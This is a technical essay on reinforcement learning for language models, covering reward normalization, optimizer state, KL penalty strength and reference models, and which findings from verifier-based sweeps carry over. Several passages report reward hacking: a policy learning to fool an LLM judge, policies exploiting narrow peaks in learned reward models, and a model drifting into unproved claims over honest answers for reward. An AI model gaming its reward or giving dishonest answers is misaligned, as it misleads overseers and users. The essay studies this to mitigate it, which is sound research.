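Rewards normalized with running statistics adjust slowly to a new reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* includes the usual form, (r − μ)/s, where μ and s are a running mean and standard deviation. Suppose the old scores had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new ones have a mean of 4. At first, an average response gets a reward of (4 − 1)/0.5 = 6 instead of 0. If μ keeps 99% of its previous value at each update, it reaches only 3.6 after 200 updates. If μ is a plain average over 1,000 batches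 of old scores and 200 of new ones, it reaches only 1.5. Developers can avoid the delay by rescoring saved responses with the new model and using those scores to set μ and s before the first update.

The optimizer also keeps information about gradients from the old reward model. AdamW, which Ackermann and colleagues use, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average adapts much faster than the second. If a weight's gradient changes from 1 to −1 when the reward model changes, the first average stays positive for six more updates, so the weight moves the wrong way for 3% of a 200-update round. If the new gradients are instead a tenth as large as the old, the average of squares falls so slowly that the weight's steps are still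 only about a ninth of their normal size after 200 updates.

Resetting the optimizer clears its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. The first step then moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small or noisy the gradient, so a short period with a lower learning rate is a sensible precaution. Rescoring old samples with the new reward model doesn't correct the old averages, because the optimizer stores averaged gradients and not the samples behind them.

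### Exploration under a changing reward

Wolf and colleagues partly blamed the failure of their continued policies on a loss of variety, which also limits what a policy can learn from a new reward model. Suppose training against the old scores has raised the probability of response 1 to 97% and left each of the other three at 1%. About 61% of groups of 16 will then contain only response 1, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups, even though response 1 is now the worst of the four.

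For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a learning algorithm that normally relies on a limit on the size of each update to keep the agent exploring. They expected this limit to be inadequate when the reward changes, so they added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability across different actions. The bonus was the only setting they changed from its usual value for ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not test it separately, so its contribution is unknown.

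Stored samples can supply the missing responses, since earlier versions of the policy wrote them more often, but they restore the lost variety slowly. If response 3 had a probability of 25% when the policy wrote it and has 1% now, its importance ratio is 0.04. Rescoring corrects its advantage to 0.4, but multiplying by the ratio reduces that to 0.016.

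## How strong the KL penalty should be and which reference model it should use

The KL penalty can slow the loss of variety in a policy's responses, because it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model that still produces varied responses. Developers also use it to keep responses within the range where the reward model is accurate, and to keep updates small. Replacing the reward model affects each of these uses differently.

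### What the penalty is for

If a verifier judges every response correctly, developers don't need the KL penalty to keep the policy near the responses that a reward model was trained on. This reason for the penalty applies again if the verifier makes errors. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves, not the direction. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses, so it can be as large for a shift towards correct answers as for a shift towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

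Even with a correct verifier, the policy can lose abilities that the verifier doesn't test. For a maths checker, these include writing a letter and solving a problem in more than one way. Lambert cites a 2026 study, *RL's Razor*, in which the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much earlier ability a model lost (R² = 0.96). The study also found that reinforcement learning tends to keep the policy close to the original model even without a penalty, because the policy learns from its own responses. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert adds that the *Tulu 3* team saw models learn maths from a verifier without getting worse at unrelated tasks. Where losses do occur, the penalty may not be enough. InstructGPT's developers also trained on ordinary text during reinforcement learning to repair falling scores on public benchmarks.

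The need for stable updates doesn't depend on the verifier's accuracy either. But stability usually depends most on how far the policy is from the one that generated the samples, not from the original model. Lambert reports that recent recipes for tool-using agents limit that distance directly, by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between generation and training. A KL penalty can also stabilise updates if the reference model is updated along with the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that favours short reasoning. Under this reward, a policy that changes too fast learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. The paper's remedy is a KL penalty measured from a recent copy of the policy.

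### The optimal policy and the scale of the reward

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

To see why the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β) maximises it, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

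r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, because exp(c/β) multiplies both the numerator and Z and cancels. The offsets that disturb a value function after a refresh therefore have no effect on the optimal policy. A change of scale does affect it, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

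Developers can correct for this by scoring the same saved set of responses with both reward models. If the standard deviation of scores for responses to the same prompt rises from 1.2 to 2.4, raising β from 0.05 to 0.10 restores the old balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Both models should score the same set because scores on the current policy's responses can also move closer together when the responses become more alike.

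Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, s, which cancels any change in the scale of the rewards. It adds the KL penalty separately, so its update has the same direction as one with undivided advantages and a penalty coefficient of β · s. With a 0-or-1 verifier, s is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and 0.24 when 1 or 15 out of 16 are. Relative to the reward, the penalty is therefore about half as strong on very hard or nearly solved prompts as on prompts where half the responses are correct. This may explain a result in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which measured how many successful groups a very small model needed to learn. The model needed about as many with both the division and a KL penalty of β = 1 as with neither.

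### The ceiling with a binary verifier

When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy depends on the task only through p, the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives its pass rate μ and its KL divergence from the reference model:

μ = p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

KL = μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

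For a prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time, these formulas give the following values. KL divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

| β | Optimal pass rate | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.23 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 0.04 | Almost 100% | 2.30 |

The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed log(1/p), however small β becomes, where p is the reference model's total probability of giving a correct response. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's correct responses and drops the wrong ones. At p = 0.1, each correct response becomes ten times as likely, so the limit is log 10, or 2.3 nats. At p = 0.5, it is only 0.69 nats. Over a set of prompts, the limit on the average divergence is the average of log(1/p).

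The limit on the divergence is higher when a reward model scores one response above all others. As β falls toward zero, the optimal policy concentrates on that response, and the divergence approaches the negative log of the response's probability under the reference model. If the response has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the limit is about 69 nats.

The table also explains why a β of 1 is so restrictive for a 0-or-1 reward, while 0.04, a common value in verifier runs, hardly limits the optimal pass rate. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate first and calculating β from it:

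1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p)

Reaching 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and β = 0.46 if it starts at 50%. The same β therefore has a different effect on a stronger starting model, even with the same reward scale.

### Why real training can drift further

The ceiling applies to the optimal policy, but many other policies also answer correctly every time. For any such policy q,

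KL(q ‖ π_ref) = log(1/p) + KL(q ‖ π_correct)

where π_correct is the reference model restricted to its correct responses. Without a penalty, all these policies earn the same reward, and nothing in the objective favours π_correct. Suppose training happens to reinforce one correct solution until the policy writes nothing else. If the reference model wrote that solution with probability one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats instead of 2.3.

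A small penalty leaves room for this too. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalised objective, which starts at p because the policy and reference model are initially the same. The objective can't exceed 1 − β · KL, so

KL ≤ (1 − p)/β

At p = 0.1 and β = 0.04, this limit allows a divergence of up to 22.5 nats, almost ten times that of the optimal policy. Even this looser limit is not guaranteed in practice, because updates from finite batches don't follow the exact gradient.

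A network may also be unable to represent π_correct. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences correct. The policy's probabilities for each token depend only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, although the other six correct sequences have a combined probability of about 49% under π_correct. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of those three. Lowering β raised the pass rate but moved the policy further from π_correct, the distribution that the penalty is supposed to select.

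The direction of the KL divergence contributes to this loss of variety. The penalty averages over the policy's responses, so kinds of response that the policy has stopped writing barely affect it. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half. A policy that uses only algebra has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.04, abandoning geometry increases the penalty by 0.028, so it raises the objective if the pass rate rises by more than 2.8 percentage points. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses and grows without limit as geometry becomes rarer. Developers can track it to detect lost variety even if they don't include it in the objective.

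### Why coefficients are not comparable

The β values in published recipes differ by more than a factor of 100, but so do the meanings of one unit of reward.

| Recipe | One unit of reward | β | KL divergence that costs one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A lead that implies a 73% preference | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
| Touvron and colleagues | One standard deviation of the whitened scores | 0.01 or 0.005 | 100 or 200 nats |
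| *DeepSeekMath* | One standard deviation of the group's scores | 0.04 | 25 nats |
| *Tulu 3*, with a verifier | One tenth of the reward for a correct answer | Up to 0.15 | 6.7 nats or more |

Anthropic's penalty was almost negligible. At a divergence of 25 nats, it subtracted 0.025 points, and a lead of that size raises a predicted preference from 50% to 50.6%. *Tulu 3* has the largest coefficient in the table, 0.15, but it rewards a correct answer with 10 points. On a 0-or-1 scale, the equivalent coefficient would be 0.015, which is lower than the table's 0.04.

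Some developers choose β by comparing the size of the penalty with that of a particular reward. In runs that rewarded varied responses but not correctness, *UpSkill* (2026) set β to 1 to make the penalty similar in magnitude to the reward. One model solved 53.4% of problems before training, 61.6% after training without the penalty and 55.0% after training with it. The penalty kept the model closer to its original behaviour, as intended, but removed most of the unplanned gain in accuracy.

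Specifying a KL divergence and adjusting β to reach it avoids the problem of scale. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues did this with a controller:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β grows if the policy is too far from the reference model and shrinks if it is too close. Because e is limited, β can change by at most 2% per update. After a refresh that doubles the reward scale, the controller would need at least 35 updates to double β, or about a sixth of a 200-update round. Rescaling β at the refresh would avoid that delay. The controller also can't determine the right target, which depends on how far the policy can move from the reference model before the new reward model becomes inaccurate.

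### A fixed or a moving reference model

In a project with several rounds, developers can keep the original model π₀ as the reference or replace it with the latest policy at every refresh. If each round reaches its optimum, the two schemes treat old reward models very differently. With a fixed reference, the policy after round k is

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(r_k/β)

where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Only the latest reward model, r_k, appears. Earlier reward models have no effect on the optimum, even if the policy continues from the previous round instead of restarting.

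With a moving reference, each round multiplies the previous policy by a new factor:

π_k ∝ π_(k−1) · exp(r_k/β) ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/β)

The scores of all k reward models add up, and their sum is k times their average, so the final policy is the same one developers would get by training once from π₀ against that average with a coefficient of β/k. Errors in the earlier reward models therefore persist, and the total penalty weakens with every round.

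Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write responses A and B, and A is truly better by 1 point. The first reward model wrongly scores B 2 points above A, and every later one is correct. With β = 0.5, the ratio of A's probability to B's under the optimal policy changes as follows.

| Round | Score of A minus score of B | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 to 55 | 1 to 55 |
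| 2 | 1 | 7 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

With the fixed reference, the policy corrects the error in one round. With the moving reference, it takes until round 4 to catch up, and then its preference for A keeps growing even though the new reward models add no further evidence that A is better.

Adding the scores of different reward models helps when their errors are independent. When scores are summed over four rounds, the true difference between two responses grows fourfold, while the standard deviation of independent errors only doubles. Errors that all the reward models share, such as a preference for longer responses, also grow fourfold.

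With a correct verifier, each round adds the same reward again. The optimum moves towards π_correct, but its total divergence from the original model can't exceed log(1/p). In theory, a moving reference is therefore much safer with a verifier than with a succession of imperfect reward models.

Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference in every iteration. They note that a similar method, which uses the previous iteration's policy instead, resembles maximising the reward without a penalty. This is because β/k in the formula approaches zero as rounds accumulate. These results assume each round reaches its exact optimum, but a real round may stop long before that. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, for example, the starting policy mattered a great deal.

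### The penalty in verifier runs

In *Lecture 5*, Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Mistral's Magistral and Skywork-OR1 among the reasoning models trained without a KL penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero was an early open replication of DeepSeek's reasoning training that used ordinary PPO and rule-based rewards. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO with looser clipping, also omits the penalty. According to Dymetman, the argument for dropping the penalty is that it is unnecessarily conservative for long reasoning.

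The practice is not universal. Lambert notes that DeepSeek-R1's objective includes a KL term and that the Kimi K3 report mentions none. He says the recipe for the earlier Kimi K2 had no KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists K2 among the models that kept one.

*ARMOR* (2026) presents evidence that dropping the KL penalty can harm longer training runs. It continued training a model from the stage where overoptimization begins and measured accuracy on AIME24. Without a penalty, a DAPO run got worse immediately. Its KL(π_ref ‖ π) rose sharply, which indicates that the policy had lost some of the reference model's ways of reasoning. A very strong penalty (β = 1) kept training stable but prevented improvement. Because these runs began late in training, they don't show that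 a shorter run needs a penalty.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, also argues for keeping the penalty in long runs. The team used DAPO's techniques and a higher sampling temperature to maintain variety, but found that a KL penalty was a more effective and more stable way to do so. As training continued, the penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank, so the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer.

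Near the optimum for a fixed reference, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty cancel, so the policy stops changing even if the verifier still rejects some answers. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes the KL divergence and its gradient zero, leaving only the reward gradient. Unlike setting β to zero, a reset restores the penalty as soon as the policy starts to change again.

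Training agents that use tools over many turns has revived interest in stability. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out command-line tasks, with tests as the verifier. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Lambert, a member of the team, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. The team instead used a 32-bit last layer, larger groups of responses and more reliable test environments. Fixing the environments alone could turn a run that collapsed at 300 steps into one that trained smoothly to 1,000. In this case, the penalty had been limiting the damage from problems that the team could fix directly. Lambert mentions Cursor's Composer 2 as an agent whose training did bring back a KL term.

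### The same task with a verifier and a judge

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with two sources of reward, training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. In one set of runs, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with access to the right answer judged correctness. Both rewards also included points for format. The table shows the true accuracy after training.

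| Reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. But it prevented the larger model from collapsing when the judge provided the reward. Without a penalty, that model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Because the task and the policies were the same, these results strongly support the view that the value of the penalty depends on the reward. The size of the effects is less certain, since the team did not tune β for these runs and repeated only the 0.5-billion-parameter runs with several seeds.

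A KL penalty doesn't always prevent a policy from exploiting a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every weight. Gao and colleagues also saw no measurable benefit from the penalty in their gold scores.

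Ackermann and colleagues did find that a KL penalty helped in chat runs with learned reward models when they tuned β for each model size. The penalty raised win rates from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. But penalising the size of the policy gradient, with no KL term, worked better at all three sizes. The team attributes this to policies often exploiting narrow peaks in the learned score, where a small change in the response produces a large change in reward. Penalising large gradients steers training away from these peaks without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

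Rewards that a model calculates from its own confidence can also lead to collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a KL penalty with a β of 0.005 slowed the collapse of response length under such a reward but did not stop it.

### Moving the reference without changing the reward

The same study by Ackermann and colleagues includes the most detailed test of reference resets with a learned reward. They trained summarization policies with GRPO against a frozen reward model and reset the reference model to the current policy, usually every 200 steps. They then used a gold reward model to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries.

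| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Since resets weaken the total penalty, the team checked whether a lower β alone would produce the same gain. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Dividing β by the number of the current round while keeping the original reference helped, but less than the resets did. In another comparison, a run with resets and β = 0.3 reached about the same learned score as a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, but a significantly higher gold score.

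The difference must therefore come from the path training takes. The team found that within each round, the gradient rose, then shrank after the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses also fell. Longer rounds gave better results, although 400 steps per round took too much computation for regular use. This suggests waiting until after the reward has levelled off to move the reference, whereas ProRL moved it to escape a plateau.

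In the chat runs, resets beat a fixed reference by 0.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, but trailed it by 0.5 points at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 at 3 billion. The gains on summarization may therefore depend on the task or the reward model. All these runs kept the reward model frozen, so they do not show whether old errors accumulate when it changes.

### Whether to relax the penalty after a refresh

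The argument for relaxing the penalty is that retraining moves the region where the reward model is accurate. Suppose the latest policy is 30 nats from the original model, and labellers have just compared its responses. The new reward model should be most accurate on responses like these. If the original model remains the reference and β = 0.05, the penalty still subtracts 1.5 points from the policy's reward and pulls the policy back towards responses that only older comparisons cover. Making the latest policy the reference removes that deduction and penalises departure from the newly labelled responses instead. The 2025 ablation by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, in which a new reference produced most of the improvement, is consistent with this argument.

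However, new labels don't restore the policy's other abilities or the variety of its outputs. Distance from the original model still matters for both, and a penalty with a moving reference no longer measures that distance. If the previous policy had already overoptimised, a penalty measured from it would also make the correction harder. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies often failed to recover even with a negligible penalty.

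Lowering β and moving the reference are therefore different decisions. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the original model but doesn't keep it near the latest labels. Moving the reference usually requires a higher β. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues searched β values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. By the formula for repeated rounds, five rounds at 0.3 give the same total penalty as one round at 0.06.

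Developers could also use two penalties, one with strength β₁ for leaving the previous policy and one with strength β₂ for leaving the original model. The same derivation as before gives the optimum

π_k ∝ π_(k−1)^a · π₀^(1−a) · exp(r_k/(β₁ + β₂)), where a = β₁/(β₁ + β₂)

Each round multiplies the influence of every older reward model by a, so old errors fade. If the reward stops changing, the policy settles at the optimum for a single penalty of strength β₂ measured from the original model, so the total penalty no longer weakens without limit. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.25, the wrong preference for B in the earlier example disappears in round 2, and the policy favours A by 7 to 1 in round 3. None of the experiments above tested this combination, and it requires running two reference models on every response.

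Whichever scheme they choose, developers should compare the latest policy with earlier ones on fresh labels before making the latest one the reference. If its true quality has fallen, an earlier checkpoint is a safer reference, because the penalty will pull the policy away from the errors it has since learned instead of preserving them.

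## Which findings from verifier-based experiments carry over

Developers who can't tune every setting can draw on published sweeps, large sets of runs that vary the parts of a recipe. The 2025 sweep by Khatri and colleagues and another from 2026 both used a fixed verifier to score every response, so their findings may not hold when the reward comes from a learned model or changes between rounds.

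### What the sweeps measured

Khatri and colleagues ran most of their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model and Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems. An automatic checker gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The team held out 1,000 problems, and after every 100 updates the policy wrote 16 responses to each. They then fitted a curve to the average pass rate R on those problems, with C as the computation spent so far in GPU-hours:

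R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the finished recipe with 768 responses per batch, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. On that curve, the policy makes 90% of its possible gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000.

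The team tested the curve by extrapolation. In the leave-one-out runs, they fitted it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and compared its prediction with the results from the next 8,000. For their longest run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and kept training to 100,000. The results stayed close to the prediction in both cases. But these predictions were easier than the doubling of computation suggests, because the longest run had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and reached only 98% by 100,000.

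The estimated ceiling also depended on the choice of formula. For the longest run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data gave 1.0. When the team left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's estimate fell to 0.74 and the sigmoid's did not change. The team treats differences of less than 0.02 between ceilings as noise, based on three repeats of the recipe.

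Other studies found such curves harder to fit or less reliable. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only the runs with 20-million-parameter models had enough data to determine the full sigmoid. For larger models, the researchers used a straight line in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of reward, so the fit gives no estimate of a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that how accurately the curves extrapolate depends on the mix of training problems and the skill being measured. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

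The 2026 sweep asked how to divide a fixed number of responses. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on problems with a reward of 0 or 1. If each update uses P problems and n responses to each, and training lasts M updates, the total number of responses is

C = P · n · M

The team fitted a sigmoid to the held-out reward for each number of responses per problem, n, and looked for the highest curve at each budget. The best n grew with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems, with 32 problems per batch, 512 remained the best n among tested values up to 2,048. On hard problems, the best n levelled off earlier.

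### Why one curve cannot cover several reward models

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. It also needs a fixed reward. A pass rate of 0.6 means the same thing throughout their runs, but average scores of 0.6 from one reward model and from its replacement may describe policies of very different quality. If developers join the two sets of scores into one curve, A no longer represents a performance ceiling.

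A frozen reward model keeps the units the same, but its score can rise while true quality falls. The sigmoid can't represent that fall, because it always rises towards A. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the initial policy is 1.00, 1.45, 1.68 and 1.78. The gains roughly halve each time, so a sigmoid would fit these four points well and predict a ceiling a little above 1.8, but at a distance of 9 the true reward is only about 1.1.

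Rounds may also be too short for the curve to apply. Khatri and colleagues exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 1,000 updates, from their fit because the pass rate rises almost linearly before it starts to follow the sigmoid. Llama 2's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations. The tasks differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but a round of that length could end before it reaches the part of training that the sweep measured. In a short round, a setting that learns quickly may be better than one with a higher ceiling, although Khatri and colleagues recommend prioritizing the higher ceiling in long runs.

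Even a separate curve for each round depends on earlier rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) demonstrates this with a verifier. Its 3-billion-parameter model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Claiming that it follows earns a reward of 0.6 even without a valid proof. Answering that it doesn't follow earns 0.831, but only if the model also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list.

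At first the checker accepted 66% of the model's lists, so the average reward for attempting one was 0.66 × 0.831 = 0.55, less than the reward for the unproved claim. When the researchers trained the model on this reward from the start, it soon gave the honest answer for only 4% to 15% of the statements that didn't follow, and for at most 47% after 160 updates. Training on a different reward first changed the outcome. In these runs, the researchers initially rewarded only answers the checker could confirm, which raised the acceptance rate to 77% and the average reward for attempting a list to 0.64. After they switched to the original reward, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three seeds.

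Some methods store weights computed from the reward in their training data. The ICLR Blogposts article *Scaling Online RLVR Done Right with Decoupled Generation & Optimization* proposes generating responses from the reference model once, weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and training on them for several passes. If a new reward model lowers one response's score by 1 and β is 0.5, that response's stored weight is about 7.4 times too large relative to responses whose scores didn't change. Developers would have to recalculate the weights each time they retrain the reward model.

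### Running one recipe under two rewards

The most direct way to test whether a finding carries over is to run the same recipe with a verifier and with a learned reward. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) did this in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, using GRPO on Polaris-53K to train a 3-billion-parameter model separately with rule-based rewards, a low-compute approximation of a process reward model, and an actual 7-billion-parameter process reward model. For each, they looked for the share of compute spent on policy updates that gave the highest training reward.

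The best share of computation to spend on updates was about 0.72 with the rule-based rewards and 0.44 with the process reward model. Much of this difference may come from counting the computation used for scoring. Suppose a run spends 72 units of computation on updates and 28 on generating responses. If scoring those responses with a reward model takes another 64 units, the share spent on updates drops to 72/164, or 0.44, although the policy trains exactly as before. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the result doesn't mean process reward models need less learning. The computation used for scoring is a weaker explanation for the result with the low-compute approximation, whose best share was also about 0.45.

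On final-answer accuracy, the setting with the most updates did best or tied for best with every reward, which suggests that this choice transfers. The best results for the five rewards ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%. With 500 test problems, the standard error is about 2 points, so these results are too close to rank the rewards. The team used few seeds, only two responses per problem, and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

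Lanchantin and colleagues compared algorithms, including online DPO and GRPO, using both a verifier and a reward model. When a maths checker supplied the reward, online DPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on MATH-500, at 58.7 and 58.1. When a frozen reward model was used for chat, DPO led on AlpacaEval by 83.1 to 75.2 with GPT-4 as judge, while GRPO led on ArenaHard by 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o as judge. The near-tie under the verifier therefore did not carry over to chat, though the tasks and some training settings also differed. Neither study reports retraining a reward model, so both are evidence about fixed reward models.

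### Loss aggregation, clipping and normalization

Loss aggregation determines how much each token counts. Suppose a prompt has two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 900. Averaging within each response makes a token in the long response count one ninth as much as a token in the short one, while averaging over all 1,000 tokens makes them count equally. In early tests, Khatri and colleagues got the highest ceiling by averaging over all of a prompt's tokens, but in their finished recipe the choice hardly affected the ceiling.

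Findings about aggregation methods may not carry over to a reward model that overrates long responses, because the aggregation method then affects how strongly training reinforces that error. Such a reward model could also push responses towards the length limit, even if the same recipe keeps them well below it with a verifier. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses hit that limit.

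In the sweep, changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss changed the ceiling, while truncated importance ratios worked about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. These ratios depend only on the policy's probabilities, so the argument that truncation keeps updates stable applies to any reward. The best limit may still differ between a verifier and a reward model. Letting the policy change faster helps when the reward is correct, but it also leads the policy sooner to responses that a reward model scores wrongly.

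Findings about advantage normalization are less likely to carry over. With 16 responses per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts by a factor of about two at most. A reward model can produce much smaller standard deviations. If it scores four nearly identical responses 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the policy learns from differences that may be noise. Khatri and colleagues' finding that the three normalization methods performed equally well is therefore weak evidence about learned scores. Bottman and Oblomkov note that even with a verifier, dividing by the standard deviation changes the point at which their model becomes dishonest, because their reward has more than two values.

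### Batch size and responses per prompt

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, raising the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses lifted the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.610 to 0.645, but it raised C_mid, the compute needed to achieve half the total gain, from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves show the larger batch overtaking the smaller one at about 38,000 GPU-hours. Developers who replace the reward model long before that point might never benefit from the larger batch.

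The advice on learning rates is more likely to transfer. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got their best results by scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch with eight times as many responses needs a learning rate about 2.8 times as high. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the same rule, with the Adam optimizer, gave roughly the same learning curve at different batch sizes in both of its workloads. The rule concerns random noise in the gradient, which larger batches average out whatever the reward. They don't average out a reward error that recurs across responses. If a reward model adds half a point to any answer with a list in it, a larger batch makes the push towards lists more consistent.

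Sampling more responses per prompt has a similar drawback. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that it helps the policy discover rare correct solutions to hard problems. With a reward model, it also turns up rare responses that the model overrates. If the policy writes such a response once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including at least one, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. A correct verifier avoids this problem because every response it scores highly is worth learning from.

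### Lag, KL strength and run length

Khatri and colleagues found that lag limits of 4 and 8 steps worked equally well. They also reported similar ceilings for continuous generation and large alternating batches, but an appendix lists the choice between the two among the few that change the ceiling. Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments with a frozen reward model support a lag of one update, but the evidence for longer lags is mixed. With a refreshed reward model, the importance ratio still corrects for lag, as long as developers rescore or discard samples with old scores.

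Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their sweep provides no evidence about how strong one should be. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that a KL penalty combined with an entropy bonus gave the best reward on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones, so the best setting depends on problem difficulty even with a single verifier. In GSM8K runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the larger model collapsed without a penalty only when a judge supplied the reward, which is direct evidence that verifier results on KL strength don't transfer.

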